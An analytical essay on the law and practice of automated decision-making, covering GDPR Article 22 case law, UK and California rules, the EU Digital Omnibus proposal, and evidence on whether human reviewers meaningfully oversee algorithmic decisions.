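For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a right that people must exercise or a prohibition. The article uses the word "right" and is in the chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object to the use of one's data, which a person has to exercise. If Article 22 works the same way, an organisation may automate decisions as it likes until someone complains. The data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines instead treated it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

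The structure of the article supports the authorities' reading. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can ask for human intervention. If the main rule also took effect only on request, people would have roughly the same entitlement with or without an exception, and the exceptions would seem to have little purpose. The consent exception would be especially odd, since a person who has just agreed to an automated decision is unlikely to object to it.

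The Court settled the matter in SCHUFA, holding that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle" that applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note on the case by the law firm Bristows, gives the same interpretation.

A regulator's work differs greatly under the two readings. Suppose a lender's software has refused 50,000 people and 40 of them have objected. If Article 22 were a right that people had to invoke, the regulator would examine only how the lender responded to those 40 objections. The other 49,960 refusals would be lawful, even if most of the people affected did not know that software had refused them. Under a prohibition, the regulator can examine all 50,000 refusals without waiting for a complaint. The lender must show which exception covered the system from its first day of use, because the GDPR requires organisations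 to demonstrate compliance.

Under a prohibition, a lender with no exception has also acted unlawfully towards applicants whom any sensible loan officer would have turned down.

### SCHUFA and the score that was a decision

SCHUFA sells German businesses scores that predict how a person will behave, for example whether they will repay a loan. It places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will act as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she considered wrong.

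SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

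On the first of the three conditions, the Court held that the concept of a decision was broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed the second, that the calculation was automated profiling. The third, a significant effect on the applicant, was harder to establish because a score has no effect until someone acts on it. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It held that because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score already affects the applicant significantly and is therefore a decision.

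The Court's other reason was that accepting SCHUFA's argument would let companies avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If only the bank counted as deciding, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency. The bank might owe one but generally could not give it, because it does not know how the agency calculated the score.

Under this reasoning, the score can fall under Article 22 even when a bank employee acts on it. If that employee nearly always follows the score, the agency has made a solely automated decision, whatever the bank's own position.

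The argument about the gap is persuasive, but the test is awkward to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, observes that a SCHUFA score was not obviously a decision, and that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description to settle the point. Another court might find different facts. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, summarise the ruling as applying when lenders rely heavily on the scores. The agency's duties thus depend on how lenders use its scores. The same score could count as a decision if a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, but only as information if the bank weighs it against payslips and savings.

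A regulator applying the test needs the bank's records as well as the agency's. A high refusal rate among people with low scores is some evidence that the bank relies on the score, but it is not proof, because the unpaid debts that lowered the score might have led the bank to refuse anyway. Comparing similar applicants on either side of the cut-off would give stronger evidence. If the bank lends to 70 per cent of those just above it and 2 per cent of those just below, although their incomes and debts are nearly the same, the score almost certainly explains the difference.

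Once the score counts as a decision, the agency needs its own exception. It usually has no contract with the applicant. It might try to rely on the lender's contract, since Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", meaning an organisation that determines how and why it uses personal data. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis, a German provision on scoring, and seriously doubted that it was valid because it regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The Court of Justice left Wiesbaden to decide whether the provision was valid, but noted that without it SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would automatically be in breach of the prohibition.

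### What the person may learn

*SCHUFA* left open how much a credit agency must reveal about a score. The Court of Justice of the EU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency claimed trade secrecy and lost in October 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already supplied enough information. That information showed CK as having very good credit, although the profile the operator received had apparently led to the opposite conclusion.

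CK went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency would have to disclose. The list included:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data produce the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

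The Court of Justice confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation, but it did not adopt the list. The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that they would have passed with one fewer missed payment.

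Such an explanation helps a person decide whether to contest a refusal, far more than a page of coefficients would. It is less useful for checking whether the company is telling the truth. The expert was concerned about this, reasonably so given the two contradictory profiles.

The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly deals with that concern. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A regulator may therefore see the formula even when the applicant does not, and can compare it with the explanation. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to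 supply proper information.

The GDPR guarantees the right to this explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22. A company can therefore deny that it owes one by saying that an employee made the decision, and the applicant, who sees only a refusal, has little basis for disputing this. An explanation of how missed payments affected a score also does not reveal whether anyone looked at the application.

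### One declined loan under three laws

Suppose someone applies online for a personal loan. A credit agency scores the applicant just below the lender's cut-off, and the lender's software refuses the application within seconds, without any employee seeing it.

In the EU, the automatic refusal of an online credit application is an example given in recital 71 of the GDPR, so the prohibition applies and the lender needs an exception. It will probably argue that the contract requires automated decisions because it can't handle its applications any other way. If that argument fails and the lender has neither explicit consent nor a law authorising the decision, the refusal is unlawful. The credit agency may also need an exception for the score. If an exception applies, the applicant can contest the result, demand an explanation and ask for a person to look at the case.

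The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed Britain's default rule by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Software may now make significant decisions alone unless they involve special category data. The lender still needs a lawful ground for using the applicant's data, such as its legitimate interests, but no longer needs a separate exception to let software decide alone. Article 22C requires the lender to tell the applicant about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

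California also allows automated decisions by default. Its privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas that include lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must notify people before using the technology and explain its logic on request, though it may withhold trade secrets. People can opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result.

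California's rules mostly do not apply to an ordinary bank loan, even though they list lending. The state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, which covers most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. The applicant would rely mainly on federal credit law, which requires lenders to give reasons. If the same software rejected a job application, the California rules would apply in full.

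| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software refuses the loan alone** | Unlawful unless the contract, a law or explicit consent covers it | Lawful if the lender provides the safeguards | Mostly outside the rules because of the federal exemption |
| **Health data contributed to the refusal** | Needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Much the same as in the EU | No separate ban on automated decisions |
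| **An employee properly reviews the score and refuses** | Outside Article 22 for the lender, but the score may still be a decision | Outside the rules for the lender, with the agency's position unsettled | Outside the rules |

The agency's position in Britain is unsettled because British courts may consider Court of Justice judgments given since Britain left the EU but are not bound by them.

EU and UK rules differ most when health data is not involved and the lender can't show necessity. The gap may be small for a large online lender, since the contract exception could well cover it in the EU. It is wider for a company that has few applications or no contract with the person. A British regulator also has less to examine before harm occurs. An EU regulator can object that a system should never have decided alone, but a British one will usually have to show that the safeguards failed, which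 means looking at how the lender treated people who complained.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The EU is considering a change that would bring its rules on automated decisions closer to Britain's. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Commission estimated that the package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

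The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft from February, reproduces the Commission's wording. That wording drops the phrase about a right not to be subject to automated decisions and allows a significant decision to be "based solely on automated processing" only where one of the same three exceptions applies. For the contract exception, it would no longer matter whether a person could have made the decision.

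The first change, which Rijo describes as the Commission's attempt to move away from reading Article 22 as a prohibition, is smaller than it looks. The new wording permits solely automated decisions in only three cases, so it still forbids them in all others, whether or not anyone objects. A lender without an exception would break either version. Losing the word "right" might still matter in court, because critics have reason to fear that judges would interpret a permission with conditions less strictly than a prohibition with exceptions.

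The change to the contract exception would have more effect in practice. The Commission defends it as a matter of legal certainty. A person could make almost any decision that software makes, only more slowly, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the exception would almost never apply. A lender that handles thousands of applications can't plan its operations if the rule's meaning depends on how many staff a regulator thinks it should hire. The Commission's text would still require the lender to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

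The objection is that only the necessity requirement in the contract exception obliges a company to justify using a machine. Without the comparison with a human decision, the exception could cover nearly any contract decision a company would prefer to automate. *The Digital Omnibus*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards and the proposal an attempt to weaken it.

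It would be unreasonable to deny the exception to every lender that could in theory hire more people. But a regulator could ask whether human review is practicable at a particular lender's volume, and the Commission's wording seems to rule out that question too. The word "necessary" would remain, so the Court would eventually have to decide what it still requires.

Europe's data protection authorities took a middle position. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the proposal. They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. But they also supported clarifying the exceptions, the law firm Stevens & Bolton reports, and in its *Digital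 Omnibus* statement the EDPB asks for the changes to be made "meaningful and legally sound".

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has moved towards the authorities' position. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the Article 22 amendment from the Council's first compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, says that the second compromise keeps "the structure of the prohibition" and its basis in individual rights. Part of the Commission's idea survives, however. The note explains that a recital would state that automation can be necessary even where a human could make the decision.

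A recital guides interpretation but is not binding as an article is. A lender could cite it to support the contract exception, but a court could still hold that "necessary" requires more. For the declined loan, the Council's version would probably lead to the same result as the Commission's in most cases, but would give regulators a better argument in unusual ones.

The Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), left the article and the recital unchanged from the previous compromise. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Summaries by The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), and White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, focus on the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and neither mentions automated decisions. The April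 compromise on Article 22 has therefore probably survived, though only the mandate's wording can confirm it.

Supporters of the wider reform think the Council has given up too much. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, says the package has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council for deleting the Commission's new definition of personal data. A narrower definition would take some automated decisions outside the GDPR, and therefore outside Article 22.

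Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Germany had wanted the package's likely effects assessed first. Talks between the Council and the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until the two agree, the present Article 22 remains in force. For now, it will also be the main rule on automated credit decisions, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for credit scoring systems until December 2027.

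## How to tell whether a person or the system decided

The EU and UK rules on solely automated decisions apply in full to a loan refusal if a bank employee merely confirmed the software's result, but do not apply if the employee properly reviewed the application. Similarly, where no statute lets a computer decide for a public body, an official must have exercised the power and not just signed for it. Whether a decision was permitted can therefore depend on how an employee handled a single file, perhaps in less than a minute.

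Deployers gain from having a reviewer even if that person never changes a result. By paying a reviewer's salary, a company can claim to fall outside the data protection rules. The reviewer also attracts the blame when a bad decision comes to light. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", protecting the system much as the front of a car protects the driver.

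Many organisations prefer to call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" rather than automated decision-making, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority. The ICO infers from this that fully automated decisions are rare because people are still involved. This inference is weak because the organisations chose the labels and have a reason to prefer them.

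Organisations' reports about their own checks are not much better as evidence. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight at all. But when the ICO looked at recruitment tools with more than 30 employers, it found that employers often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

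### What regulators ask for

In the British statute, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for such involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
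- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO applies these criteria to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. The review must also happen before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or only entering its data does not count as human involvement. By that standard, the Australian aged-care assessors who fill in the Integrated Assessment Tool would not count as having made a decision.

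An example in the draft shows that a little human involvement may be enough. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager looks at the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. That seems right if the manager might have excused the lateness, for instance because the trains were not running, but much less so if every flag leads to a warning.

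The criteria aren't final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes its guidance on automated decisions as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) still lists that guidance as forthcoming.

The EDPS focuses on the quality of decisions and offers no legal interpretation. It takes four conditions from earlier research: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition covers incentives, because an employee whose bonus depends on clearing files quickly may have full authority to override the system but a good reason never to do so. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to presume that the system is deciding.

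The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights takes a similar view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* calls for someone more senior with the power to suspend the whole system, which a person who reviews single files rarely has.

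Put together, these demands give a regulator six things to ask about.

| Subject | Evidence to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | The written power to change a result, and past overrides that took effect | Managers may discourage what the rules allow |
| **Information** | The screen and documents the reviewer sees | A summary by the same system may omit the fact that matters |
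| **Training** | Course material, including examples of the system's mistakes | Attendance does not prove understanding |
| **Time per case** | Log entries for opening and closing each file | An open file may be sitting unread |
| **Workload** | Files per reviewer per day, and any targets | A monthly average can hide days when nobody could keep up |
| **Override rate** | The share of results changed, by reviewer and type of case | A low rate fits both a good system and an inattentive reviewer |

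Time and workload are the easiest to check, because the deployer's logs probably record them already and the regulator doesn't have to judge any individual case. A reviewer who clears 400 loan files in a seven-hour day spends an average of 63 seconds on each, which is too short to read a file containing payslips and three months of bank statements.

It is hard to establish from documents alone whether a person has the authority to override a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category. But the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too many cases and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Someone who read only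 the rules would have missed these constraints and concluded that the advisers decided.

### Why 99 per cent agreement proves little

Regulators and auditors use the override rate, which appears to be the most direct measure of whether a person or the system decided. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS rightly says this raises questions about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement, but the figure can't show whether they were.

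Suppose a lender's software processes 10,000 applications, and an employee reviews each result before it takes effect. The employee overrides the software 100 times, so the agreement rate is 99 per cent. At least two very different kinds of reviewer could produce this record.

Suppose two reviewers each oversee 10,000 applications, and the software gets 1 per cent of them, or 100, wrong. The first reviewer finds and corrects every error. The second never opens a file and overrides 100 results at random. Only about 1 of those overrides will correct a real error, and the other 99 will turn correct results into wrong ones.

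| | Perfect reviewer | Random rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the software** | 99% | 99% |
| **Software errors corrected, out of 100** | 100 | About 1 |
| **Correct results spoiled** | 0 | About 99 |
| **Wrong decisions after review** | 0 | About 198 |
| **Planted errors found, out of 50** | 50 | Usually 0 or 1 |

Without a reviewer, the lender would have made 100 wrong decisions. The rubber stamp nearly doubles that number while producing the same statistic as the perfect reviewer.

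The last row of the table gives a way to tell the perfect reviewer from the rubber stamp. Someone adds 50 files whose correct result is known, attaches a wrong result to each, and counts how many the reviewer catches. The perfect reviewer catches all 50. The rubber stamp has a 1 per cent chance of catching each one, so it catches 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 on average. Its chance of catching none is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, and its chance of catching at most one is about 91 per cent.

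Most reviewers will catch some of the 50 planted errors and miss others. A reviewer who finds 30 has a measured detection rate of 60 per cent, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 72 per cent. A test of this size can identify a reviewer who approves files without checking them, but it is far too small to rank the members of a team.

Airports use Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments and then shows screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends testing the people who review automated decisions in a similar way, mainly to keep them alert, since attention drops when errors are rare. A regulator could also use the test records to measure how often reviewers notice a mistake.

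The test is easy to do badly. The planted errors have to resemble the system's actual mistakes, because a reviewer can catch absurd errors and still miss realistic ones. The files should describe invented applicants, or someone must remove the errors before a real person is denied a loan. Testers must also count how often the reviewer overrides correct results, because a reviewer who rejects everything would find all 50 errors.

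Discretionary decisions are particularly hard to test because they often have no single correct result. A tester can still plant a clear error in the material prepared for the official, such as another person's income record or a summary that omits the claimant's illness, and see whether the official notices. This tests whether the official considered the circumstances, as the law usually requires.

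Some reviewers could also decide a sample of cases before seeing the system's output, as the EDPS suggests for non-urgent work. If reviewers agree with the system 99 per cent of the time when they can see its answer and 85 per cent when they can't, seeing it probably changes some of their decisions.

None of these tests measures whether the reviewer has the authority to change a result. An aged-care assessor might spot every planted error and have no power to correct any of them. A regulator therefore needs evidence both that the reviewer could change the result and that the reviewer was paying enough attention to know when to do so.

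### Experiments on human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty system and point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

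The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany used AI recommendations in hiring and lending decisions. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues gave some participants recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, gave others recommendations from a system without that design, and gave a third group none. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The EDPS reports that they also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not those interests had been stated.

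The fact that the rates were equal matters more than how high they were. A reviewer who follows bad advice as often as good advice does not filter out the bad, like the rubber stamp in the lending example. The biased system's discrimination therefore passed through a step that would count as human involvement under many laws.

Language models seem to have a similar effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose among equally qualified job candidates with advice from a simulated language model. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

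Professional expertise helps people resist a system's wrong suggestions, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

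Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored 85 per cent on diagnosis, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73 per cent. The trial is small, but it suggests that a training course is not enough to stop doctors from being misled by wrong advice.

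Explanations don't reliably stop reviewers from accepting wrong recommendations. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, some of them with machine recommendations. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Extra work may also discourage reviewers from correcting errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI-generated suggestions and accepted more wrong ones when they had to enter the correction themselves. An override button that opens a long form might therefore reduce overrides even when reviewers are allowed to make them.

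The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a software fault at a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The office used a risk score to help staff decide which calls to investigate, and the fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. This was close to a planted-error test on real work, and the staff did fairly well.

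Reviewers with independent information can apparently notice a wrong result, while those who see little except the system's output tend to accept it. But in several of these experiments, 30 to 50 per cent of the advice was wrong. Reviewers have far less reason to stay alert if a system errs once in a hundred files, so a detection rate from a laboratory is likely to overstate the share of errors they would catch.

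### Flags and the Universal Credit test

When a system flags claims for checking, it determines who has to answer questions and produce documents, and whose claims nobody will examine. The flag is not a decision in law, because it neither grants nor refuses anything. A person may make every later decision in the process without having chosen whom to check.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is in this position with the model it is testing for Universal Credit. The model helps select claims for Targeted Case Reviews, and researchers have warned that it may disadvantage some claimants, IBTimes UK reported in November 2026. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether someone is receiving the correct amount. The department may find an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud.

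A review can be serious for the claimant even if the payment never changes. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), a disabled woman says the DWP "destroyed" her life by repeatedly reviewing her claim although it knew about her history of suicidal thoughts. Claims can be selected for review without a machine-learning model, so her account is evidence of how a review can affect someone but not of how the model performs.

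In a written parliamentary exchange, Spencer and Greenwood's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. Lilian Greenwood replied on 22 October that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. That answer is compatible with the test, because a Targeted Case Review checks accuracy and is not in itself a fraud investigation. The word "directly" also does not rule out a model that selects a claim which an employee later refers.

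The British safeguards cover such a flag only if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. A request for bank statements probably doesn't have one for most claimants. But the ICO points out that a decision with little impact on most people can be significant for those at risk, and says an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can tell who is at risk. This advice is a good argument for treating the selection of claims as a significant decision if the model makes it with no meaningful human involvement. The department's best reply would be that an employee decides whether to open each review. A regulator could then ask the six questions about that employee.

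An older DWP model looks for suspicious requests for an advance on Universal Credit. In a letter to MPs, DWP said that over three years it had identified about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then reviewed and rejected. That figure doesn't show how much control staff had, because the letter leaves out how many flagged requests they approved. If the model flagged 7,100 requests, staff rejected almost all of them, but if it flagged 70,000, they approved nine out of ten.

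Even the full count would not show whether staff were deferring to the model, since they might reject nearly every flagged request because nearly all of them are fraudulent. A regulator could ask the department to put some unflagged requests in the same queue, hide which ones the model had selected, and compare the rejections. If staff approve requests when the flag is hidden but reject very similar ones when they can see it, their decisions depend largely on the flag.

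Human review cannot correct bias in which claims a model selects. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that the advances model discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. If two groups of 10,000 claimants had the same rate of incorrect claims, but a model flagged 10 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of the other, the first group would face 1,000 reviews and the second 500. Perfect reviewers would clear every claimant who had done nothing wrong, but they would never notice this difference because they would see only flagged claims.

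### The duty to ask whether the system works

English public law offers a further test for officials who make a decision themselves but rely on a machine. The test is whether the official asked the right question and took reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. It comes from Lord Diplock's judgment in a 1976 House of Lords case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The House of Lords found the order unlawful. The education secretary had never established whether the council could manage without the teachers.

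Huq argues that this duty to inquire extends to software. An official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should examine the facts of the case and also ask whether the system is suitable for the purpose and how reliable it is. How much the official must ask depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the recommendation. A benefits officer who refuses a claim largely because of a risk score would presumably have to ask how often the score is wrong about people in the claimant's situation.

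The argument fills a gap, since the safeguards in Article 22C don't apply once a person is meaningfully involved. It would also make things difficult for a public body that relies on nominal reviewers. The body would have to show that somebody looked into the score's reliability or, if it says its officials didn't rely on the score, that they considered each case themselves.

Still, the duty is a weak one for a regulator to rely on. The authority itself mainly decides what to ask and how far to pursue it. Under *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. An agency that has read the supplier's test results might well satisfy the court, even if the supplier tested the system on a very different population. The duty also doesn't bind private banks, and a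 claimant who doesn't know that software was involved is unlikely to sue.

Paul Craig, a leading writer on administrative law, doubts that the *Tameside* standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the standard is adequate because when an official relies heavily on a system, its reliability becomes central to whether the decision is rational. An earlier case, *Bridges* (2020), gives Huq's view some support. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken the law by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. But the court based that ruling on a statutory equality duty, which requires more of public bodies than *Tameside* does.

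### The case against human review

Some critics accept that human review often fails and conclude that it is the wrong safeguard. Palmer, in *The red flag for AI?*, compares it to the British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, objects to having a person check each decision before it takes effect, which limits the software to the speed of the slowest reviewer. Palmer still wants competence, authority and independence, but in the oversight system as a whole.

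Palmer would test systems before use, monitor them live, install circuit breakers that halt a system that goes wrong, and have a different AI model review the output. For a small class of serious decisions, Palmer would keep a human who can listen to the person affected and change the result. Palmer says a second model can review decisions as well as a human or better, but offers no data.

The experiments make using a second model as the reviewer more plausible than it may sound. A human reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors sets a low standard, and a machine does not get tired. But two models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar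 errors, even when they came from different companies.

Suppose the lender's software makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. An automated checker that misses 20 per cent of them leaves 20, but one that tends to fail on the same cases as the software might miss 70 per cent and leave 70. How often the checker and the software agree doesn't show which kind of checker the lender has. The planted errors test software just as well as they test people, so it would be reasonable to ask anyone who proposes an automated checker to run them on both the checker and the human reviewers it would replace.

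Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have a say before the agency could go ahead. Neither a reviewer nor a second model would count as a safeguard until somebody had tested it.

If a second model checks the first and agrees with a refusal, the decision is still solely automated, even if the second model catches more errors than a human reviewer would. The rules on solely automated decisions therefore still apply. British law usually allows such decisions, so a British lender whose reviewers catch 3 of 50 planted errors would do better to admit that the software decides and give applicants the right to contest the result than to keep paying people to approve its decisions.

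## How regulators find out that a system is in use

A regulator must know that a system exists before it can check whether the system is permitted, or plant errors to test the people who review its decisions. The people affected often don't know about the system either. A rejected applicant gets a letter that looks the same whether an employee or a program made the decision.

Sometimes the organisation discloses the system in a public register, a privacy policy or a notice to the person concerned. Otherwise the regulator depends on complaints, questions from journalists and members of parliament, and its own inspections.

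Complaints work best when people can see that something has gone wrong. iTnews reports that in April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman confirmed it was investigating complaints about the Australian aged-care tool, five months after the tool became mandatory. Both the assessors and the older people could see results that looked wrong. Similarly, Robodebt drew press attention because thousands of people were getting letters about debts they did not recognise. But a candidate whom a recruitment tool ranks 300th out of 400 hears nothing, like most candidates, and has no particular reason to suspect software.

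### Four of 23 Australian agencies

In October 2025 the Australian Information Commissioner's staff tried to find out which federal agencies automate decisions, using only searches that any member of the public could make. They identified 64 statutes that allow a computer to make decisions, and 23 agencies that could rely on them. They then searched those agencies' websites, AI statements and freedom-of-information pages.

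The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* (January 2026) reported that four agencies disclosed that they automate decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. No agency had published a policy on automated decisions. Outside evidence suggested that at least two more agencies were automating decisions without disclosing it.

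One agency wrote in its AI statement that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight. The reviewers then learned from the explanatory statement to a piece of secondary legislation that the agency's online portal calculated fees automatically. The AI statement may still have been true, because a fee calculator need not involve AI. The Commissioner therefore wants agencies to disclose every kind of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning.

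The study does not show that 19 agencies are hiding their use of automation. An agency may have a power to automate and never use it, and the Commissioner did not ask the agencies what they did. The searches found no sign of automation at nine of the ten silent agencies.

Because the reviewers started from the statutes, they could not have found an agency that automates decisions without a statute authorising it. A regulator concerned with legal power most needs to find such agencies. The New South Wales revenue agency was one of them when its software took money from debtors' accounts.

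Disclosure also reveals little if it is too general. The four agencies that disclosed included the health department, which is responsible for the aged-care tool, and Services Australia, which ran the job seekers' payments. The health department's page gave basic information and a few brief examples. A reader probably wouldn't have learned from it that assessors couldn't change a result.

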